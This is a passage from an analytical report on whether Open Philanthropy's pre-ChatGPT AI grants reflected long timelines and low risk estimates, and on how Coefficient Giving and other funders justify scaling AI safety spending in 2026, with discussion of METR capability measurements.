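### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 for general support in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI (2016) said the grant was the largest it had ever received and had a strong chance of being renewed the next year.

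Open Philanthropy stressed that it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. Its staff found the work especially hard to evaluate, so they arranged reviews of five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best. All five were in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) gives reasons for and against funding MIRI. Technical advisers thought MIRI's research programme could do less to reduce risk than other kinds of research. The consensus was also that the programme would probably be useless if deep learning produced transformative AI within the next 20 years. In MIRI's favour, it had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values, its research might improve, and a grant would increase the number of people doing such research.

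A commenter in the 2025 discussion recalled from the grant report that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI any sum between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy's staff consulted them, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. Yudkowsky's opponents in the discussion didn't confirm the rumour. If the commenter remembered the report correctly, concern about appearances may have cost MIRI up to $1 million that year.

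Later grants to MIRI were much bigger than the original one. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it had kept the original grant small because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach compared with other research and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced a further grant, which a committee had investigated.

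| Year of grant | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |

The 2019 grant began before the 2017 grant had run out. If MIRI spread both evenly, it was receiving about $2.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2019, five times as much as in 2016. Karnofsky says his timelines stayed roughly the same in the years before 2021, so a change in his forecast is unlikely to explain the increase.

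### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked readers to correct a story he had been telling in private. He believes that two opinions governed Open Philanthropy's AI funding before ChatGPT: that the median date for AGI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of "utter ruin" was 10 percent or less. He also believes the organisation promoted these opinions over ones he considers saner. His main examples are Cotra's report and Carlsmith's. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both were representative, and that MIRI should expect the same general outlook to determine its chances of a grant.

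He said he would change his mind if someone showed him that, before ChatGPT's release, people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had been allowed to decide where substantial amounts of money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation and publicity behind such views. It wouldn't be enough to show that staff could disagree freely, or that mid-level employees had posted their own opinions on a forum. He chose ChatGPT's release as the cut-off because he thinks it made short timelines respectable, so holding them no longer took courage.

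He also refused to count public statements that conceded a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared them to an announcement made on a sinking steamship. Someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in an expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10 percent chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. He seems to agree that there is a danger, but the passengers are less likely to hurry after hearing him.

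This complaint is reasonable when applied to publicity but much less convincing when applied to grants, because Karnofsky's stated reason for making AI a high priority was a 10 percent chance. Anyone who excludes such statements altogether is assuming that a probability below 50 percent can't determine where money goes, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

### Shah on technical research

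Shah accepts both of Yudkowsky's numbers, saying that if he had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole in about 2020, he would choose a median timeline of roughly 30 years and a roughly 10 percent chance of ruin. He thinks this leaves out a lot of detail. He wrote that he had some non-public knowledge of the matter.

But Shah doubts that these beliefs changed many grants for technical research. He argued that people nearly always focus on scenarios that are early and dangerous, where they expect their work to make more difference, so a funder with a median estimate of 15 years would have funded much the same research. He said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund public campaigning, but remembers few such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

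On timelines, the 2016 assessment of MIRI supports him. One objection to agent foundations was that the work would be useless if deep learning brought transformative AI within 20 years. A funder that planned only for the 2040s or later would have had no reason to raise this, and might have liked patient theoretical work. Staff counted the early scenario against MIRI even though Karnofsky thought it might be only 10 percent likely, so in this case it did influence a decision.

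Later events also supported the objection. AI advanced through deep learning, and by the early 2020s Yudkowsky had concluded that technical work on AI safety would not be finished in time. MIRI then shifted mostly to warning the public.

Shah's argument is weaker for the risk estimate. A funder who thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely may well fund the same experiments as one who thinks it is 30 percent likely. But a funder who thinks it is 90 percent likely might reasonably give up on most experiments and pay for attempts to stop AI development. Shah's reply covers only technical research, so it doesn't address whether a much higher risk estimate would have moved money out of research altogether.

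### Shlegeris on which scenarios received the money

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, went further than Shah. He wrote in the same discussion that, as far as he could tell, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two numbers. He thought Open Philanthropy would have made hugely different grants if it had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away and less than 10 percent likely to end in ruin. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence about timelines but acknowledged that he was offering no comparable evidence about risk.

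He also objected to the steamship analogy. Open Philanthropy was acting on the possibility of AI within 20 years when hardly anyone else was, so for the analogy to fit, he argued, the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

Part of Shlegeris's claim could be true even of someone who fully accepted a median of 30 years. Half the probability would fall within those 30 years, so they would still spend a lot on earlier dates. If the probability rises steadily between the years Karnofsky gave in 2021, his figures imply about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI within 30 years and about a 32 percent chance in the rest of the century. He would have had reason to aim about half the money at the next 30 years before allowing for any extra leverage, even though his median was almost 40 years away.

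So Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Shlegeris was describing which scenarios attracted money, while Yudkowsky had asked whether people who disagreed with the long median timeline and low risk estimate could direct money. Shlegeris noticed this himself, and pointed out that high-risk, short-timeline scenarios could have had a lot of influence even if every member of staff had thought them unlikely.

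He also addressed Yudkowsky's actual question, writing that many staff had median timelines under 30 years and risk estimates above 10 percent. He believes that most people working on grants motivated by AI risk thought a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. He found Carlsmith's paper silly at the time.

If that is right, some of these people probably had real power over funding. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. A programme officer who put the risk at 30 percent could therefore have influenced grants even if others in the organisation disagreed. But Shlegeris named no one who held such a view and no grant that followed from it. Redwood has also received money from Open Philanthropy,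 so he probably knows more about the funder than most outsiders do, but he also has a reason to describe it generously.

Yudkowsky mostly denied that the money helped, rather than disputing Shlegeris's account of it. He thinks that when a funder says AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for papers just in case, the papers it gets tend to do more harm than good. He suspects that the funder selects researchers who share its outlook, and that researchers know what their funder would like to hear. Shlegeris called this a poor description of the staff's attitudes. Yudkowsky's accusation here is different from the original one, because a funder could direct all its money at scenarios where AI arrives early and is dangerous, and still pay for bad papers.

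### Karnofsky on predictions and decisions

Karnofsky accepted that his timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable events were, but he objected to concluding that the grants were therefore bad. A trader can make a good decision about whether to buy a share, and hedge against unwanted risks, without carefully estimating the probability of every future price. Similarly, a funder can look for grants that do well across many possible timelines.

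He said that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what it should do if it had only ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things. He thought a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason for urgency.

Karnofsky also thinks that in many cases Open Philanthropy would have done worse if it had followed the people with the shortest timelines. Many of them, he recalls, wanted it to fund more research on making AI safe and put less effort into policy. Some wanted it to give out as much money as possible. He says he wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away.

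This seems to conflict with Shah's reply. If people with shorter timelines would have spent the money differently, then it did matter whose beliefs guided the spending, at least for the balance between research and policy. Shah may still be right about the choice of projects *within* technical research. Or the people Karnofsky remembers may have preferred research for reasons that had little to do with timelines.

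The general point about predictions and decisions is sound, and the grants to MIRI give it some support, since the staff considered an early scenario that they thought unlikely. But most of the evidence about Karnofsky's planning comes from Karnofsky himself, and he didn't include any of the plans he made for three, five or ten years. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the exercise changed a large share of the grants or only a few.

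### The advisers who kept quiet

Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this outside. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

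The commenter did not name the hosts, so nobody can check the story directly. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, remembers something similar. He commented on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that the people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

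These recollections support both sides. People with much shorter timelines had access to the grantmakers, which makes it less likely that a 30-year median went unchallenged. But if advisers were asking for secrecy, the public saw less alarmed opinions than the funder heard. Yudkowsky had complained about this difference between the views Open Philanthropy tolerated in private and those it promoted.

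Yudkowsky and the commenter explain the silence differently, however. Yudkowsky thinks people at Open Philanthropy arrived at beliefs that wouldn't embarrass them in front of their funders and friends. The advisers in the commenter's story had a strategic reason to keep quiet. Karnofsky had published a related reason in 2016, when he wrote that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already led to some inaccurate media coverage and might bring on premature or harmful regulation. Someone can have that worry and still believe the danger is great.

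### What Open Philanthropy's staff published before ChatGPT

The public side of the charge is easier to check, because the statements have dates.

| Date | Author | Published view | Fits Yudkowsky's description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Median of about 2050 | Yes |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | About 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 | Yes |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 | Yes |
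| May 2022 | Carlsmith | Risk above 10% | No |
| Mid-2022 | Cotra | Median of 2040 | No |
| August 2022 | Karnofsky | Little sympathy for takeover odds below 10% or above 90% | Only partly |
| *November 2022* | | *ChatGPT comes out* | |
| January 2023 | Davidson | Median of 2043 | No, but too late to count |

The best-known numbers up to the end of 2021 fit the charge well. Yudkowsky also remembers that Open Philanthropy's leaders who disagreed with Cotra's date mostly thought it was too early. Karnofsky's median of 2060 is consistent with this.

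The estimates then moved toward Yudkowsky's view during 2022, before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy also lists among its staff's key writings a 2022 essay in which Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful systems they could by the most straightforward route. Even with that condition, this is a striking claim for an employee of a supposedly complacent funder to publish.

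Cotra and Carlsmith described their 2020 and 2021 reports as personal opinions. Yudkowsky had already excluded employees' own opinions, but he can't fairly apply that exclusion only to their later estimates, treating the longer timeline as Open Philanthropy's position and the same author's shorter one as a private opinion. The best argument for treating them differently is that the original reports took far more work and got far more attention than a short update or an added note.

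Karnofsky had co-founded the organisation and was one of its leaders. When someone quoted his statement about takeover odds, another participant dismissed it, thinking it came after ChatGPT, but accepted it as fairly good evidence once others had traced it to August 2022. Yudkowsky still thought it was unhelpful, and compared it to a remark made on a sinking ship. The statement is a weak form of what Yudkowsky had asked for, because Karnofsky said only that people should not be very confident either way, and a reader could agree with that and still put the odds at 10 percent.

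Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but it is very unlikely that it had been suppressed until the public mood changed. An engineer who worked on the report wrote that the basic model already existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was more or less finished before ChatGPT appeared. Shah added that a timid bureaucracy could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, reversed its policy, revived a buried report and polished it in two months. Neither point meets Yudkowsky's request for something the public could read at the time.

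Whether Open Philanthropy promoted the longer dates depends partly on what "promoted" means. Shah doesn't remember it doing anything mainly for that purpose, and thinks it published the reports so that people could discuss them. Cotton-Barratt too saw the reports as sincere attempts to work things out in public. He thought Yudkowsky overstated his case but was roughly right about how other people's beliefs had differed from Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky agreed that the reports were sincere, but thinks Open Philanthropy underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines free of social influence.

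Cotra asked readers not to share her main graphs, which suggests she was not trying to promote her estimate. One commenter recalled that her report also mentioned advisers she respected who had shorter timelines. At the time many effective altruists expected AI even later than she did, so the report may have led some readers to expect it sooner. Still, when an organisation funds most of a field, people notice the estimates its staff publish, whether or not it advertises them.

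### Limits that had nothing to do with forecasts

A grant that looked excellent on any timeline could still go unfunded, because Open Philanthropy recommended grants but Good Ventures had to agree to pay for them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, says Good Ventures used to agree almost every time.

This changed around 2023 or 2024. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and that by default it wouldn't enter new ones for the time being. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. It was also reluctant to support some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

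Moskovitz said that he spends some energy, as well as money, on nearly every cause he funds. He also has to deal with criticism of each cause, which he finds harder when he isn't convinced of its value. He would rather have someone who feels strongly about such causes take them over. Habryka believes that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. Habryka is not neutral, since Lightcone had lost part of its own funding. Neither man's explanation involves the date of AGI.

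It can be hard to tell whether a donor's restrictions or a shortage of good projects limits funding, as the dispute over right-of-centre work shows. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that there were too few good projects, and that other donors had millions of dollars available for any that turned up. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could run such projects, partly because of its earlier choices. If he is right, a donor's preferences can reduce the number of applicants before anyone rejects a proposal. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open to work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case.

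All of this happened after ChatGPT's release, so it can't explain the earlier grants that Yudkowsky was asking about. Before then, Open Philanthropy often had more money for AI than it could find good uses for. Berger said in 2021 that the team responsible for the long-term future was spending significantly less than its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. A higher risk estimate would have increased spending only if it had also persuaded the staff to accept weaker projects, which Karnofsky says he resisted.

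Yudkowsky might attribute that resistance to the beliefs he objects to, since a funder who expected disaster soon should be willing to try some weak projects. That is a fair reply to a funder with unspent money, but only if weak projects are merely wasteful. Yudkowsky thinks that most safety work does harm when it isn't good, because it distracts people or gives them false hope. On that view, he should also want a high standard for grants, and his real disagreement with Open Philanthropy is over which projects would meet it.

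### How much of the charge holds up

Yudkowsky is largely right about what Open Philanthropy's staff were publishing in 2020 and 2021. He is wrong if he means that a 30-year median decided how much AI mattered to the funder, because Karnofsky had made AI a priority on the grounds that transformative AI might arrive much sooner. His examples also fit the grants to MIRI poorly, because Open Philanthropy made the three grants in the table before either Cotra or Carlsmith had published a report. The reports can't have determined those grants, but they may have expressed views that the staff already held, and may have mattered more from 2020 onwards.

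The risk estimate is harder to judge than the timeline. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, which is close to the attitude Yudkowsky describes. The main evidence against Yudkowsky's description is Shlegeris's memory of what his acquaintances believed. The public pages on the MIRI grants cover the quality and usefulness of the research, but not how likely anyone thought ruin was.

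Outsiders also can't tell from a grant what the funder believed. One participant in the 2025 discussion gave the example of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which staff could have made because they expected AGI soon, because they expected it late, or because OpenAI's leaders were persuasive. The public can't check Yudkowsky's recollection of what staff told him in person either, and nobody in the discussion offered a record of those conversations.

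Some of this evidence probably still exists. Karnofsky's plans for short timelines would show which grants he thought such timelines justified, and internal assessments might show whether officers with high risk estimates got their way. After reading about the confidential talk in 2018, one participant wished that people who can't publish their beliefs would at least publish a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. If the advisers had published a hash in 2018, they could now prove what they believed then.

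## What funders say in 2026

Coefficient Giving's leaders now write openly that transformative AI may come soon. Their fullest statement is *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a first-person post from after August 2026 by the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking. That person appears to be Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, based on Berger's March 2026 letter.

### Where the extra money comes from

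| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to the AI work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the total for 2024. Some of these commitments cover several years, so grantees will receive less than the full amount in 2026.

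As late as March, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers had little time, and he expected some of them to spend it helping to start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first.

In addition to shorter timelines, Oehlsen cites an expected wave of new donors. She wants AI safety organisations to be large enough to use the new money well when it arrives. Smith reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets.

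The same expectation has raised giving to causes unrelated to AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient raised the amount it had set aside for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion, citing expected growth in future funding. AI giving might therefore have risen a good deal in 2026 even if nobody at Coefficient had changed their mind about timelines.

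### Oehlsen's evidence

Oehlsen writes that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive sooner than they previously thought, potentially within a few years. Her own timelines have also shortened, which she attributes largely to rapid progress in AI capabilities, revenue growth at the leading AI companies, her own daily use of AI, and the rise of agentic coding, in which an AI writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision.

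Progress in coding is the most relevant item on this list because Cotra and Davidson predict that AI will speed up its own development, which involves programming. Berger's letter mentions that Anthropic's coding agent helped build another of the company's products. But coding is unusually easy to train for because a computer can check whether a program works, while it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Rapid progress in coding is therefore weak evidence about when AI will be able to choose research directions well.

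Revenue, unlike benchmark scores, shows that customers find today's AI worth paying for. Rosenfeld, Oehlsen's deputy, writes in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion a year later and $9 billion at the end of 2025. He thinks AI progress will either stall fairly soon or drive the global economy.

Tenfold annual growth can't last long, since it would take Anthropic's sales from $9 billion to $9 trillion in three years. Sales could slow because the keenest customers have already signed up, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. A company could also earn hundreds of billions of dollars from coding tools without having an AI that can do a scientist's job.

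Growth across the industry can also speed up without any company growing faster. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the leading companies' combined revenue growth at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined rate rose towards 10x, even without either company speeding up.

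Personal use is the weakest evidence. Rosenfeld wrote in the spring that he didn't yet find AI very useful for his work, so two people running the same programme had quite different experiences. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) said a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

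The experts' changes of mind would be stronger evidence if they had reached them independently. Rosenfeld relies on METR's graph of AI progress and on Cotra, who became more worried after seeing new results on the same graph. Cotra worked at Coefficient until 2025 and now works at METR. Treating the graph and her reaction to it as separate evidence counts much of the same information twice. Other experts, including the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring, still give much later dates, though that survey used a demanding definition of AGI.

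Berger was struck that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it hadn't. That is a good reason to trust those forecasters more, but he added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent experience in this way can also drive bubbles.

### What METR's graph can show

METR's graph plots each model's *time horizon*. A model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

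METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, or growth of about 3.6x a year, and a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, or about 6.9x a year.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says this trend has moved faster than she predicted. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40. By early March, METR had measured the January model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about twelve hours. According to Rosenfeld, she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

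But METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, the new model had barely improved on the old one, and at the top it had already passed Cotra's 40 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

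Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress in the years when models were crossing the easier range, but it can't explain the jump from five hours to twelve.

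Another doubt is whether the recent pace of AI progress will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. Companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but after that only about as fast as the budget itself grows. The post still treats the current rate as a sign that AGI may be about three years away.

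In November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was still exponential on some of these tasks. Models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

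The gap may be very large in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in this work with the length METR's trend would suggest for equally capable models. The METR-style estimate is 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

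If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about five doublings, or roughly two years at METR's faster rate and three at its slower one. That would delay transformative AI without making it remote. But Naam thinks the gap is widening. If so, the delay would keep growing, and METR's trend would be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

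For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

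METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. In Davidson's model, AI has to do 18 to 44 percent of the tasks to raise research output that much. The true share could be higher, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers can't increase just by working faster.

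Suppose someone thought in late 2025 that transformative AI was ten years away at the pace of progress then. At a steady twice that pace, the wait would be five years. At 1.3 times the pace it would be about eight years, and at 3 times a little over three. If progress kept accelerating, the wait would be shorter still. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. These estimates all assume that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of research, which the November tests give reason to doubt.

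Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

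The assessment supports Oehlsen's view that progress is fast, but Coefficient had committed its $352 million in August without it. The assessment does not support a high estimate of the immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

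### A manager's judgement instead of a model

Oehlsen describes her reasons in one paragraph and says she is uncertain about the projections. She gives no median year, probability distribution or estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and neither does Berger's letter. In 2020, by contrast, Cotra explained her forecast at length and published a spreadsheet with it.

Oehlsen's claim that transformative AI "may arrive soon" is arguably more honest than a precise date that depends on a guess about nematodes, but it gives critics much less to dispute. Hobbhahn could explain why Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was too low, and Kokotajlo could replace her inputs and get 2030. Nobody can do the same with a manager's impression of agentic coding. Even if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2032, nobody could show that Oehlsen was wrong, because the claim is compatible with almost any outcome.

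The change probably came partly because Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025. Berger was glad that other organisations could now employ people to do this kind of work, but felt a growing need for researchers who could turn it into plans for grants. He described rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026.

Rosenfeld comes closest to giving a risk estimate. He wrote his letter for friends and family in April, and Coefficient published it in May. He lists three dangers that could kill billions of people or be similarly bad: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, a small group seizing extreme power, and AI itself taking over. He guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid them, which puts the combined risk below 50 percent, but he doesn't say how far below. He still considers the risk "frighteningly high" and thinks a sensible world would coordinate to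 slow down.

He describes these views as a minority position. When he shared *A personal letter on transformative AI* on the EA Forum, he added that he wasn't a subject-matter expert and that readers shouldn't treat his claims as independent evidence. A commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, a bet that would have required setting a date.

Cari Tuna, who funds much of this work, told Stanford PACS that she also changed her mind, because she saw the evidence of AI progress accumulate and trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument. That is a sensible way for a donor to decide, but some of those colleagues rely on outside forecasters, and both groups look at METR's graph. If the graph is misleading, Tuna could hear the same mistake from several people who seem to confirm one another.

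### Planning for two futures

Coefficient hedges by giving different teams different assumptions. Claire Zabel's team, which started in 2025, plans only for short timelines, while the other AI teams each cover a subject and allow for a range of dates. Oehlsen thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI takes much longer.

The grants she describes fit this account. Money for computing power lets existing researchers run bigger experiments almost at once. By contrast, Coefficient gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute needs time to recruit people and produce results, so it would be a poor choice for a funder sure it had only two years. Oehlsen doesn't give a budget for Zabel's team, so it is hard to tell how much of the billion dollars depends on short timelines.

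### Speed and evaluation

Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and investigations are shorter. Oehlsen writes that staff time is the main limit on Coefficient's impact.

Some people who advise donors worry that short timelines encourage grantmakers to act on trust. With so much at stake, a grantmaker may feel it is best to give money to promising people quickly, and then never find out whether it helped. These critics also think that independent evaluators should measure what difference a grant made, which is separate from Coefficient's job of choosing the best available grant. One adviser recalls an organisation reporting as a success that someone it had placed in government had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. The administration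 had ignored the memo and done the opposite about a week before the organisation reported this.

The main reply is that waiting has drawbacks. Oehlsen argues that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Tuna makes a similar point about lead poisoning, which harms children's brains irreversibly. Her colleagues identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but were slow to act, partly because they waited for more data, and she regrets the delay.

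Delaying a project loses more of its value when timelines are short. If a project would do good at a steady rate for the four years before transformative AI arrives, investigating it for three months first loses about 6 percent of the project's value. If there are twenty years left, the loss is about 1 percent. Even on the four-year timeline, investigation would be worthwhile if it made the average grant just 10 percent better.

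This reply also applies only to checks before a grant. A funder can approve money in 12 days and still agree with the grantee on a few results to look for in six months. The critics say reporting on these results can take a grantee less than half a day. With more than $1 billion going out in a year, the findings could improve the next round of grants even if timelines are quite short.

### What other funders have published

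Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes most of its grants to reduce existential risk from AI. His priorities, as listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also supports some positive uses of AI, such as healthcare. These proposals are more detailed than any in Oehlsen's post and suggest serious concern, but the entry gives neither a timeline nor a risk estimate. His risk estimate can't be inferred from the measures either, because someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent could support the same ones as someone who put it at 60 percent.

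EA Funds, which has long housed the Long-Term Future Fund, argues for early donations in its announcement of the new Transformative AI Fund. It cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows big enough in time. New organisations need small grants before they can use large ones well, so donors who wait may find too few organisations ready for large grants. This is mainly a forecast of how fast organisations can grow, and it doesn't commit EA Funds to a year for transformative AI.

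Longview Philanthropy similarly promotes its Emerging Challenges Fund by citing its grantmakers' expertise and ability to act within days. All of these descriptions are less specific than what the Future Fund published in 2022, which gave its odds and the thresholds at which it would pay someone for changing its mind.

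## Whether a funder's views represent the field

Oehlsen cites the views of many experts as part of her case that transformative AI may come soon. Some critics complain that donors with unusual beliefs have shaped what the experts appear to think. Opinion surveys are relevant to both claims, but whether a funder's views are representative depends heavily on whom it should represent: its own staff, the people it pays, AI safety researchers in general, or everyone who does AI research.

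### Open Philanthropy's own staff

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) to pass it on to colleagues. Forty-four people answered, or about 38 percent.

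The survey asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two causes: too little technical safety research, and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Four Open Philanthropy staff members put the chance for the second cause at 50, 50, 35 and 6 percent.

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate dates from the same spring, and only one of the four was close to it. Differences in wording explain some of the gap. Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070, while Bensinger set no deadline, and Bensinger's question covered any drastic loss of value, which is broader than a takeover by power-seeking AI. But Carlsmith's numbers imply a risk of only about 8 percent if dangerous systems are possible by 2070, so removing the deadline wouldn't bring him close to 35 percent unless he thought later systems were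 much more dangerous. The rest of the gap is probably real disagreement. Open Philanthropy's contest judges disagreed just as widely two years later.

These answers give some support to Shlegeris, who remembered that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants had thought a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. They also predate ChatGPT by 18 months, so the change in public mood after its release can't explain them. But they come from only four volunteers, and Bensinger didn't report how many of their colleagues received the survey and didn't answer. The answers also don't show whether any of the four decided on grants.

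### The people it paid

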